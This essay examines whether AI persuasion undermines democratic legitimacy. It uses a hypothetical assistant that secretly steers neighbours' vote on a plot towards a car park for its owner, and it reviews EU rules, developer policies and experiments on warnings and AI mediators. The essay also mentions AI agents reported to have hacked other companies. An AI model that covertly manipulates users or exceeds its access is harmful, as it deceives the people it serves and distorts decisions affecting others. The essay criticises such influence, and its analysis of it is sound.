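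Suppose all the voters follow the same assistant, which is right 90% of the time. Each voter has become much more reliable, but the majority is right only 90% of the time, because everyone is wrong whenever the assistant is. Reliance on one source can therefore weaken this justification even if the source is honest and more accurate than its users. Manipulation is worse, because the errors also favour the manipulator.

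These justifications can fail separately, as three variations on the neighbours' story show.

| What happens | Equal power | Public reasoning | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant secretly steers everyone to the better use of the plot | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The assistant openly gives everyone the same sound arguments, and no other source is as influential | Weakened | Mostly holds | Holds unless the assistant is wrong |
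| The neighbours, all equally persuasive, mislead one another in private | Holds | Fails | Fails |

So giving up the idea that decisions bind because they follow people's wants doesn't make the April vote legitimate. The company had more influence than any neighbour, and nobody publicly challenged its claim about the soil. If the soil is good, Ben also based his vote on a mistake. But Ana can now make these complaints without proving that Carla's new preference isn't really her own.

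### Where political preferences come from

The second premise, that someone else can determine what people want, could apply to politics in general. Parties, schools, newspapers and friends shaped people's political preferences long before chatbots did. If preferences that other people helped to form can't justify a binding decision, then no election has ever justified one.

The political theorist Lisa Disch thinks it is a mistake to expect representatives just to mirror what people already want. In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), she points out that few people know enough about policy to give their representatives detailed instructions. With a slogan such as "Medicare for All", voters can see what an election is about and take a side. In the 1970s, most Americans weren't worrying about lead in their petrol, but others raised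 the issue and persuaded them to pay more for unleaded. Disch adds that if politicians waited for people to organise themselves, they would mostly hear from the wealthy, who organise most readily when their property is at stake.

Disch (2012), in *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, uses the term "constituency paradox" for the problem that representatives are expected to stand for their constituents' interests, but representation helps to create those interests. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, describes how this happens. A politician portrays a group as having certain concerns and presents himself as the right person to act on them. The group may disagree, and its members can always reply, as Saward puts it, "who are you to tell me what I want?" For example, in the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply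 worried about immigration, but the vote gave this little support.

If Disch and Saward are right, an assistant that leads Carla to care about parking is doing what politicians do all the time. Something else must then distinguish manipulating preferences from forming them.

For Disch, the difference is pretence. In the same interview, she argues that American and British leaders had already decided to invade Iraq when they staged a search for weapons to make the war look justified. She considers this worse than an ordinary lie because they went to such lengths to win the public's agreement. By this standard, the assistant manipulated both Ben and Carla, even though Carla learned nothing false, because it posed as an adviser while working for one side. But the standard is too lenient towards a company that announces its aim and then overwhelms people with claims they can't check.

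Saward's account suggests another difference. People can reject a portrayal of themselves only if they know somebody is making it. If a politician tells a crowd that they care about parking, Carla can object and find out whether others agree with her. The assistant never told her it was trying to make her support car parks, and nobody else heard what it said to her. Saward warned in 2006 that claims to represent people could become weapons for elites with privileged access to the technology for making them.

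James (2015), in *Constituency Deliberation*, doubts that anyone can tell by observation whether a representative is educating people or manipulating them. He would instead give constituents more room to respond to those who claim to represent them. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, likewise judges legitimacy by what she calls the reflexivity of the whole system, which is roughly how well it allows people to examine and challenge the way others represent them.

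These proposals shift attention away from where a preference came from. But if representation creates all political interests, no representative can betray an interest that people had beforehand, and it becomes hard to explain why some campaigns are better than others. In *Making Representations*, Saward judges claims by whether the appropriate constituency accepts them under certain conditions. Carla accepts the car park, so acceptance alone can't be enough, and the test must depend mainly on the conditions.

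The premise also overstates what AI can do. The experiments so far suggest at most that whoever controls an AI could change enough votes to matter in a close election, and it doesn't follow that the decision expresses that person's will.

### How much influence is too much

We can test whether a decision followed the company's will by asking whether the result would have been different if the company had wanted something else. In March, the garden was ahead three votes to two, but the company wanted a car park and got one. If it had sold garden tools instead, it could have left the neighbours alone and got a garden. The result would have matched its wishes either way, even though it changed only two of the five votes and needed to change only one.

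A company would rarely have this much control over a large election. Suppose a million people vote, and without the company's influence the gap between the two parties is equally likely to be anything from 20 points in Blue's favour to 20 points in Green's. The company can move 0.3% of the vote from either party to the other, which changes the gap by 0.6 points. It therefore decides the result only when the gap would have been less than 0.6 points in either direction, which is 1.2 of the 40 possible points, or 3% of elections.

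By this test, the third premise is false of most large elections. But the company still has far more power than an ordinary voter. One vote changes the gap by 0.0001 points, so it decides about 0.0005% of elections. The company's chance of deciding an election is 3%, which is 6,000 times as high. Few people would accept a law giving one citizen 6,000 votes, even if they wouldn't say that a 3% chance of deciding an election makes the result the company's own.

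We can't tell from the arithmetic where to draw the line. A popular singer's endorsement might also win thousands of votes, and most people wouldn't think it made an election illegitimate. A numerical limit would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see how the vote would have gone without the influence. Benn and Lazar object that technology companies know how effective their methods are while everyone else has to guess.

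If the size of the influence doesn't determine whether it is wrong, that may depend on who is exposed to it or who controls it.

### Unequal exposure

Christiano thinks manipulation threatens political equality when it divides society into manipulators and people vulnerable to them. He explains that most people have little time or energy for politics, so they look for information only until finding more no longer seems worth the trouble. How much they learn depends on what they have already picked up without effort at school, at work or from friends.

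He illustrates this with a model of two groups. Employers have to follow law and politics to run their businesses, and they talk to other employers who do the same. Employees carry out simple tasks, learn little about politics at work, and mostly know people in the same position. The two groups are equally intelligent, but employers start with more information, which also helps them notice what they don't know, so the gap in knowledge tends to grow.

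Sending persuasive messages to large numbers of people is expensive, so richer people pay for most of it. Their interests often conflict with the recipients' interests, for instance over how much to tax the rich. Richer people are much better able to influence others and know much more about how to resist influence. For example, Dev, a planning lawyer, and Ben, who packs boxes in a warehouse, each have one vote, but Dev is more likely to know how to check a claim about soil.

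On this account, we shouldn't simply tell Ben to be more careful, because people can't be expected to look for information they don't know they lack. Christiano concludes that everyone has a right to conditions in which they can become politically competent, including some say in how their workplace is run. He cites evidence that union members know more about economic issues than non-members in the same jobs. That fits his account, but it isn't direct evidence that union members are harder to manipulate, and he calls his whole argument "extremely speculative".

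The account is weakest on careless voters, whom Christiano sets aside. He accepts that they make public debate and decisions worse, but not that they threaten political equality. This is reasonable if we compare only Ben and Dev. If Ben had a soil test and never read it, he can hardly complain that Dev was better placed.

But Ana has to live with the result too. Whether Ben was careless or badly placed, the company gains his vote and the same extra power over her. Christiano could reply that Ana was free to persuade Ben herself, but that would be a good answer only if she could reach him as often as the assistant did and knew what it was telling him.

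Inequality among citizens also doesn't explain every case. Suppose a foreign company manipulates all five neighbours equally. They still have equal power over the plot, but very little of it. Christiano could say that citizens should share all of the power between them. His complaint would then be that an outsider has power over the group, which is closer to the view that unaccountable power is the wrong.

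### Unaccountable power

Benn and Lazar argue that looking at each person separately misses most of what is wrong with automated influence. Suppose a campaign sends a message to 25 people, knowing it has only a small chance of working on any of them, and the message changes one person's vote. Benn and Lazar think what the campaign did to that person can't be much worse than what it did to the other 24, who have only weak complaints, so it hasn't gravely wronged anyone. But if it sends the message to millions, it may decide an election.

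Benn and Lazar conclude that the main wrong is the power this gives a few people over everyone else. The companies acquired their power through private business, so users' consent is its only claim to legitimacy. They think this consent counts for little, because users have no practical way to bargain together over the terms. The neighbours' case has a further problem, because Ben may have agreed to the assistant's terms of service, but he couldn't agree on Ana's behalf to let the company influence a decision about her land.

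In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. He argues that such power is justified only if it serves good ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. Even if the car park is the better use of the plot, the company meets only the first requirement. The neighbours had no say in how the company used its influence, and they never gave it authority over their vote.

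This account covers the foreign company and doesn't require proof that anyone was persuaded. It also applies to well-meant influence. Lazar's example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to change Facebook's feed to reduce the spread of polarising posts. Many people may have welcomed the change, but one person could alter what billions of others saw.

Making such power accountable is the hard part. Benn and Lazar acknowledge that the obvious remedy is a central authority with even more power. They think giving governments this kind of access to people's digital lives would be worse than leaving it with companies, and they describe the situation as an impasse.

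A deeper problem is that preference manipulation can undermine accountability. The public holds powerful people to account by judging what they do, which works only if people can form some of those judgments without being influenced by whoever they are judging. A company that can change people's preferences may be able to change how they judge the company. If the assistant convinces Elsa that technology companies make better decisions than voters, she will oppose limits on the company's power. An elected government that used the assistant to stay popular would still be formally accountable through regular elections, but it would be influencing the voters who were meant to judge it.

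### What people would want

One way to find such judgments is to ask what people would want if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. An early version of this idea is Jean-Jacques Rousseau's "general will", which was partly the decision that each citizen would reach after due reflection. Tallent (2025) argues in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI* that AI erodes the general will, for example by putting public debate under private control and by weakening people's personal and collective will.

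The political scientist James Fishkin developed a practical version, the deliberative poll. Organisers bring together a representative sample of the public, give them information, let them discuss an issue, and compare their opinions before and after. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the result estimates what the public would want if everyone had the same opportunity, rather than what it actually wants.

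The neighbours' vote shows why such an estimate can't simply replace the real vote. Ana wants a garden, and so would Ben if he knew that the soil was good. Dev and Elsa want a car park. With two votes on each side, the result depends on what Carla would ideally want. The garden wins if that is what she wanted in March, but the car park wins if she would keep her new concern for parking after careful reflection. A soil test can't settle which is true, so whoever judges what Carla would ideally want decides the result.

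Even if we knew everyone's ideal preferences, we would still have to choose a way of combining them when there are more than two options. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three options, which could be uses for a plot of land:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Garden | Playground | Car park |
| 2 | Playground | Car park | Garden |
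| 1 | Car park | Playground | Garden |

The garden wins if we count only first choices. If we instead give two points for a first choice and one for a second, the playground wins with 9 points (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1) to the garden's 8 (4 × 2). Both methods are reasonable, and the voters' preferences are the same in each case. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that there is no single collective will that a better instrument could detect.

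Even if these problems had solutions, a government that correctly predicted what citizens would choose would not have let them choose. If you are sure that a friend would lend you her car, you still have to ask before taking it. Under self-rule, as Lafont explains in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, people make the laws they are subject to.

Revel and Pénigaud recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer chooses one "voter of the year", interviews him briefly, and then decides who will run the country. Even if the computer always picked the candidate who would have won an election, people would no longer be governing themselves. The computer would also be hard to challenge, because its defenders could take any disagreement as a sign that the critic wasn't thinking clearly enough. Revel and Pénigaud raise a similar concern about leaders who claim to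 embody the people's will perfectly, since they can silence opponents in the name of a will those opponents supposedly share.

Idealised preferences can still be a reason to reconsider a decision. Revel and Pénigaud suggest treating estimates of the collective will as a compass that guides a decision without determining it. If a well-informed sample of citizens turns against a policy, everyone else has a reason to reconsider it. Likewise, a soil test gives Ana a good reason to ask Ben to vote again, though it doesn't entitle her to recast his vote for him.

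### Conditions instead of preferences

If neither actual nor ideal preferences are enough to justify a decision, its authority may depend on the conditions in which people make it. On this view, Ana should accept the car park if she had a fair chance to find out what the others were hearing, respond to it, and try to reverse the result later. This doesn't require anyone to identify preferences free of outside influence. Four conditions seem especially important.

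**Rival sources.** If Ben can easily ask another assistant about the soil, no single company controls what he hears. Rival sources also help majorities get things right, provided their mistakes are sufficiently independent. Suppose the 1,001 voters divide about equally among three assistants, each of which is right 90% of the time. If the assistants make their mistakes independently, at least two of them are right 97.2% of the time, so the majority is too. If they all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same articles, the figure is only 90%, however many assistants there are.

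**Disclosure.** The neighbours should know that the company sells charging points and has told its assistant to favour the car park. Telling them may not make the assistant less persuasive, since labels and warnings had little effect in the experiments on book buying and writing assistants. But it would end the pretence that Disch objects to and tell Ana which claims to check. To achieve this, the company has to inform everyone affected by the decision, including people who never use the assistant.

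The chance to contest and reverse collective decisions can help justify them. Habermas's account relies on citizens being able to challenge earlier decisions when they learn something new. Evidence that persuasion fades is another reason to let them do so. Suppose 47% of a town's voters favour a car park and a campaign raises this to 52%. If 85% of the increase disappears within months, as happened to the AI's effect on opinions in the longest follow-up, support falls to 47.75% and the car park would lose a second vote.

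Second votes delay decisions that people may need soon, and they favour leaving things as they are. The company can also use the delay to repeat its campaign. But the neighbours could avoid a long wait for parking by spreading gravel on the plot and parking there for a year before paying to pave it. The harder a decision is to undo, the more it matters that the other conditions hold when people make it.

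Suppose Ana and her neighbours are voting on whether to build a garden or a car park. Whatever the result, Ana should have the right to keep her house and to criticise the decision. Rights like these limit what anyone can gain by manipulating a majority, and they protect people's ability to contest its decisions. But they don't help the neighbours choose between the garden and the car park.

Some people will find this view too permissive because, even if all four conditions held, the assistant might change what Carla wants and Ana would still have a reason to accept the result. That seems right if Ana had a real opportunity to win Carla back, since parties and friends change people's preferences too. But a fair chance to contest a decision has to include some ability to compete, and Ana's right to reply may not help her much if she has only her spare evenings and the company has a model that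 can outdo professional canvassers.

Others may find the view too strict, because no real election fully meets all these conditions. It makes more sense to treat authority as a matter of degree, since hardly any law would bind anyone if authority were all or nothing. The further an election falls short of the conditions, the weaker the reason to accept its result and the stronger the case for voting again.

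The April vote does badly by this measure. The company hid its interest, all five neighbours relied on the same assistant, and paving the plot would be expensive to reverse. Ana has good grounds to demand a soil test and a new vote, but not to plant a garden overnight, because her own preference is an even weaker basis for the decision than the vote was.

### Agreeing on the conditions

Somebody has to decide what counts as an independent source and how soon people can reopen a decision. If the neighbours vote on these rules in April, the company may be able to influence that vote too. Baum found much the same circularity in having AI designers use society's values to decide which influences on those values are acceptable.

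Part of the answer is that the basic case for the conditions doesn't depend on a vote. Suppose Dev tells Ana to accept the car park because she lost fairly. He is assuming that the neighbours could judge the options and object to bad arguments. He can't consistently assume this and also defend the company's right to hide its interest from them. The theories based on equal power, public reasoning and good decisions all support some version of the conditions, for different reasons.

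An argument like this can show that people need some disclosure and some way to reopen a decision, but not whether they should wait six months or a year. It also has to convince people the company may already have influenced. It can be sound even if few of them accept it, but whether anyone acts on it depends on how many do.

If the neighbours agree on the details of their rules in February, before they know which use of the plot each company favours, it is harder for anyone to design those details around a particular result. This safeguard is incomplete, because a company that expects to need secrecy can argue against disclosure at any time.

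The neighbours could also require that any change to the rules follow the existing rules. To weaken the disclosure rule, the company would then have to disclose its interest in weakening it. If the change also needed a second vote six months later, the company would have to keep people persuaded until then.

The first set of rules can't have this protection. But every democracy has a similar problem, because a vote can't settle who is entitled to take part in it. The possibility of manipulation makes this old problem more serious. The people who write the first rules can't prove that nobody influenced them, but they can let others challenge those rules. This extends the proposals by James and Disch from representatives to rules. If Ana can show that a rule kept her from answering the company, her complaint counts against the rule as well as the result.

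This approach depends on somebody objecting. If the assistant had won over Ana too, all five neighbours would have been content with the car park, and nobody would have contested the decision even if they had every right to.

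## Rules and institutions meant to protect how people form preferences

If an AI assistant persuaded everyone, nobody would be left to contest the result, so at least some protections have to work before that happens. Governments and AI companies can limit what a persuader does, and citizens can learn to resist persuasion. The organisers of a vote can also change how people reach a decision, so that private persuasion has less influence on it.

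### The ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of Article 5, under which a system is illegal if

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques,
- the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
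- they make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.

A regulator has to prove all of these. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Both bans have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

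The Commission's guidelines on the bans allow "lawful persuasion". According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary, a system may appeal to reason and emotion if it explains its objectives and how it works. An assistant that disclosed its owner's interest in car parks would probably be safe, but the one the neighbours used did not disclose it and so would not have this defence.

Lawyers disagree about whether the guidelines require intent. DLA Piper reads them as requiring no intent to deceive, while Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) concludes that the provider or user of the system must intend significant harm. The Act requires only that harm be reasonably likely, which counts against the second reading. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

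Small shifts across many people may escape the ban mainly because it requires significant harm. Privacy World lists the relevant harms as physical, psychological and financial. Suppose an assistant deceptively changes 3,000 votes out of a million and decides an election. None of the 3,000 is injured or loses much money. A regulator could argue that the electorate is a group that suffered significant harm, but would then have to explain why one party's victory is a harm. It would also have to show that the assistant changed votes by impairing people's judgment, which would be difficult because researchers have needed thousands of participants just to detect effects of this size. Akbulut and colleagues warn that minor harm to individuals may add up to serious harm to society, and designed their tests to detect harms below the Act's threshold.

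### Rules for elections and large services

The EU's AI Act classes AI intended to influence elections as "high-risk", which means that companies may sell it only after assessing its risks. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this to systems meant to affect how or whether people vote, even if they don't succeed, provided that voters see the output directly. The category includes chatbots that argue for a candidate, systems that target political advertisements, and apps that match voters to parties. It excludes general feeds that happen to recommend political posts and chatbots that decline to give voting advice. A general chatbot with no safeguard against giving such advice might be included, but *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), from the pro-democracy group EPD, finds the draft unclear on this point.

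These rules could easily miss a company that hides its purpose. The draft guidelines rely on the purpose that the provider specifies, which under the Act means the one given in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company that secretly told its assistant to favour one party would be unlikely to disclose this there. The rules also don't apply until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

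Since August 2026, companies launching a chatbot in the EU have had to tell people that they are talking to one. That disclosure would not have helped Ben, who knew he was talking to an AI but not which side it was promoting. The EU's regulation on political advertising comes closer to addressing his case, since it requires advertisements to show who paid for them and restricts the use of personal data to target them. But it is better suited to paid messages than to an assistant that works its owner's views into a conversation about drainage.

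The Digital Services Act seems better suited to small shifts because it deals with the effects of large online services on society as a whole. ChatGPT came under the Act's strictest rules on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to elections, and independent auditors must check its work (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). But the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is uncertain how far these duties extend to conversations in which it doesn't search the web.

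Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks it wants to control, but the first test of these powers concerns hacking rather than persuasion. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers what happened.

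### The free-speech objection

American states have less room to act because the US Constitution protects political speech. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that pretend to be human to deceive someone into buying something or to influence a vote. The law still allows a chatbot to argue for a candidate if it discloses that it is a bot. In 2025, a federal judge struck down another California law, which targeted deceptive AI-made election material, because it restricted protected speech.

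Critics of laws against AI manipulation have a serious argument. Much of the purpose of free speech is to let people change each other's minds about politics, and a ban on manipulation requires an official to decide which attempts are manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, and a government could use that uncertainty against its opponents. Limits on a chatbot also restrict its users. It is not obvious why anyone should stop a user who wants to hear the best case for building a car park.

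One reply is that free speech is valuable partly because people can answer one another, and Ana couldn't answer arguments she never heard. A rule that made the company disclose its interest, or let auditors examine its instructions, would still let it argue for whatever it liked and would apply equally to every point of view. The Commission's draft guidelines take a similar approach. They call political influence legitimate and aim to make the systems safer without restricting campaigning.

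This is a good defence of disclosure and audits, though American courts are also wary of laws that force people to speak. It doesn't justify banning a chatbot that is very good at persuading people with honest arguments. Anyone who thinks overwhelming persuasiveness itself threatens equal power among citizens would have to defend limiting speech much more directly.

### What developers promise and test

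Developers can change how a model behaves without first proving that it harmed anyone. Google has gone further than most in publishing tests of manipulation. Its safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro include results from the method used by Akbulut and colleagues, who note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related ideas in their public documents.

Companies differ in how they treat the risk. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of severe dangers it tracks under its main safety framework, and said it would address persuasion in other ways, including its restrictions on political campaigning. Companies also have different advertising policies. When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would carry no ads.

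Keeping advertisements out of the answers is the right thing to promise, because in the e-book experiment the persuasion came from the chatbot's own recommendations. But users cannot easily check whether a company keeps that promise.

Rules against particular tactics may also do little to limit influence. Manipulative cues did not reliably predict how often Google's model changed people's minds, so a developer could remove nearly all appeals to fear and false urgency and still have a very persuasive model.

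The larger weakness is that a company's rules bind its customers and its models more than the company itself. Whoever changed Grok's instructions in 2025 bypassed xAI's review. Publishing the instructions, as xAI promised to do, would expose such a change but not a slant introduced in training. A company's policies also can't stop someone from downloading an open model and training it to persuade.

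### A warning before the conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had some participants read a short message before talking to a chatbot. The message said that language models can sound confident while being wrong, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. A control group saw no message.

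In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The models argued against people's initial views, or for a randomly chosen side if those views were nearly neutral. Some participants in the second experiment learned which side the chatbot would take.

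| Experiment and warning | Reduction in the shift (points out of 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| 15 questions, general warning | 3.2 | −0.04 to 6.5 |
| 15 questions, general warning plus the chatbot's side | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). That figure is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. When they averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, they got 2.1 points, about a quarter of the control group's average shift of 8.4 points. But some of that shift may not be persuasion, because people with extreme views tend to give milder answers when asked again. If so, the warnings removed a larger share of the real effect. It seems safe to conclude that the warnings helped,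 but how much they helped is uncertain.

The result is surprising because warnings did not help people using a biased writing assistant. One possible explanation is that people can look for weak points in an argument they expect, whereas a suggested phrase becomes part of their own essay. The new message also told people to look out for selective evidence. Nobody has compared the two situations directly.

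A warning could do harm if it made people distrust accurate information. Participants' general trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.4 to +0.7). But people can keep their general trust in AI and still dismiss a sound argument in a particular conversation. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether this happened, because they chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides.

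Suppose an assistant would talk 20 people out of a mistake and 20 others into one. If a warning halves both numbers, it protects 10 people from a false belief and leaves 10 others with theirs, so people are no better informed overall. The warning makes people better informed only if the assistant misleads more of them than it corrects, or if reading the warning helps them tell good arguments from bad ones. If the soil on the plot really is bad, a warning might keep Ben from learning something he needed to know.

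Orchinik and Rand measured views soon after a single conversation, so their experiments don't show whether people would stop noticing a message that appeared every day. Companies also have little reason to show such a message. The AI Act's AI literacy duty covers companies' staff and others who operate AI for them, not the public. In July 2026, lawmakers weakened that duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to supporting its development.

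### Deliberation with an AI mediator

Warnings still leave each person to deal with the persuader alone. In a citizens' assembly or deliberative poll, people hear evidence and have to defend their views to others who disagree. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) review research in which participants learned more about the issue, moved towards more moderate views and became less hostile to opponents. They were also more willing to accept decisions they had opposed.

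Assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, and even well-funded deliberative polls reach only a few hundred people, because organisers need trained facilitators and have to pay participants. Everyone else continues to use the same feeds and assistants as before. Enríquez and colleagues propose using AI to include far more people. It could summarise thousands of contributions, translate between languages, prompt people to reflect and keep discussions civil, at little extra cost per participant.

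Some evidence suggests that AI can help groups find common ground. In a 2024 experiment, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model write statements that small groups might agree on. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56% of the time.

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied how people feel after losing, which is closer to Ana's situation. An AI interviewer asked people about their lives and views on policies such as the minimum wage. Another tool displayed everyone's predicted position and let users read and hear about the experiences behind it. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, who all faced decisions they disagreed with, those who used the display found the process more legitimate and trusted it more. They also said they understood others better, but weren't consistently more willing to talk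 to them.

People can feel that a decision is legitimate without having a reason to accept it. Ana might resent the car park less after hearing Ben talk movingly about how he expects the garden to fail, but Ben got that expectation from the company. A tool that reconciles losers to a decision is valuable if the process was fair, but it could discourage a justified complaint if the process was unfair.

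The mediator can also become a new way to influence people. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, software chose three people whose stories each user had to explore before seeing any others. The researchers selected for a range of opinions, but someone else could use the same feature to pair a sympathetic supporter with a tiresome opponent. Summaries carry a similar risk because language models tend to under-represent minority views and flatter their users, according to Enríquez and colleagues.

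Even an honest mediator depends on choices that participants may not see. Revel and Pénigaud describe platforms that look for statements supported by people who otherwise disagree. This tends to favour compromise, whereas choosing the most popular statement would favour the majority. Neighbours might learn, for example, that they all want "a pleasant shared space" without finding out that this agreement resolves none of their disagreements. In some newer systems, a model also predicts how each participant would rate a statement, so prediction errors can determine which statement represents the group.

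Organisers could reduce these risks by publishing every contribution, so that anyone can check a summary against them, and by running a second mediator from a different company. Fulay and colleagues already let users dispute the software's prediction of their view. Enríquez and colleagues would also keep language models at a distance from formal decisions, and Revel and Pénigaud oppose making the models' conclusions binding. Limiting the models' role in decisions matters most, because people can ignore a bad summary more easily than they can reverse a decision.

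### Which measures suit which influence

The table compares the measures by where they act.

| Measure | Where it acts | Evidence that it works | Influence it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques | Persuader | No measured effect on persuasion | Small shifts across many people |
| High-risk rules for elections | Persuader | None yet, as they start in 2027 | Hidden or unintended influence |
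| Digital Services Act | Persuader | None yet for ChatGPT | Possibly conversations without a web search |
| Developers' rules and tests | Persuader | Tests detect some tactics | The company's own aims, and open models |
| Warning message | Citizen | Two randomised experiments | Influence that people don't recognise as argument |
| Assemblies and deliberative polls | Decision | Many studies of participants | Persuasion of everyone outside the room |
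| AI mediators | Decision | A few experiments | Bias in the mediator |

The measures with the best evidence are not necessarily the most important. Warnings are easier to test than laws because researchers can show a warning to a random half of participants but can't apply a law to a random half of a country. The measures also depend on one another. A company with something to hide won't display a warning unless a law requires it, and an audit is of little use unless somebody can act on the findings.

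Limits on the persuader would probably have helped the five neighbours least. Their vote isn't a public election, so the high-risk rules wouldn't apply, and losing a garden may not count as significant harm. A warning might have made Ben doubt the claim about the soil. A meeting before the vote would have been even better, because Ana could have challenged the claim there.

Even if a meeting hadn't changed Carla's mind, she would have had to tell the others that parking now mattered more to her, and one of them could have asked what had changed since March.
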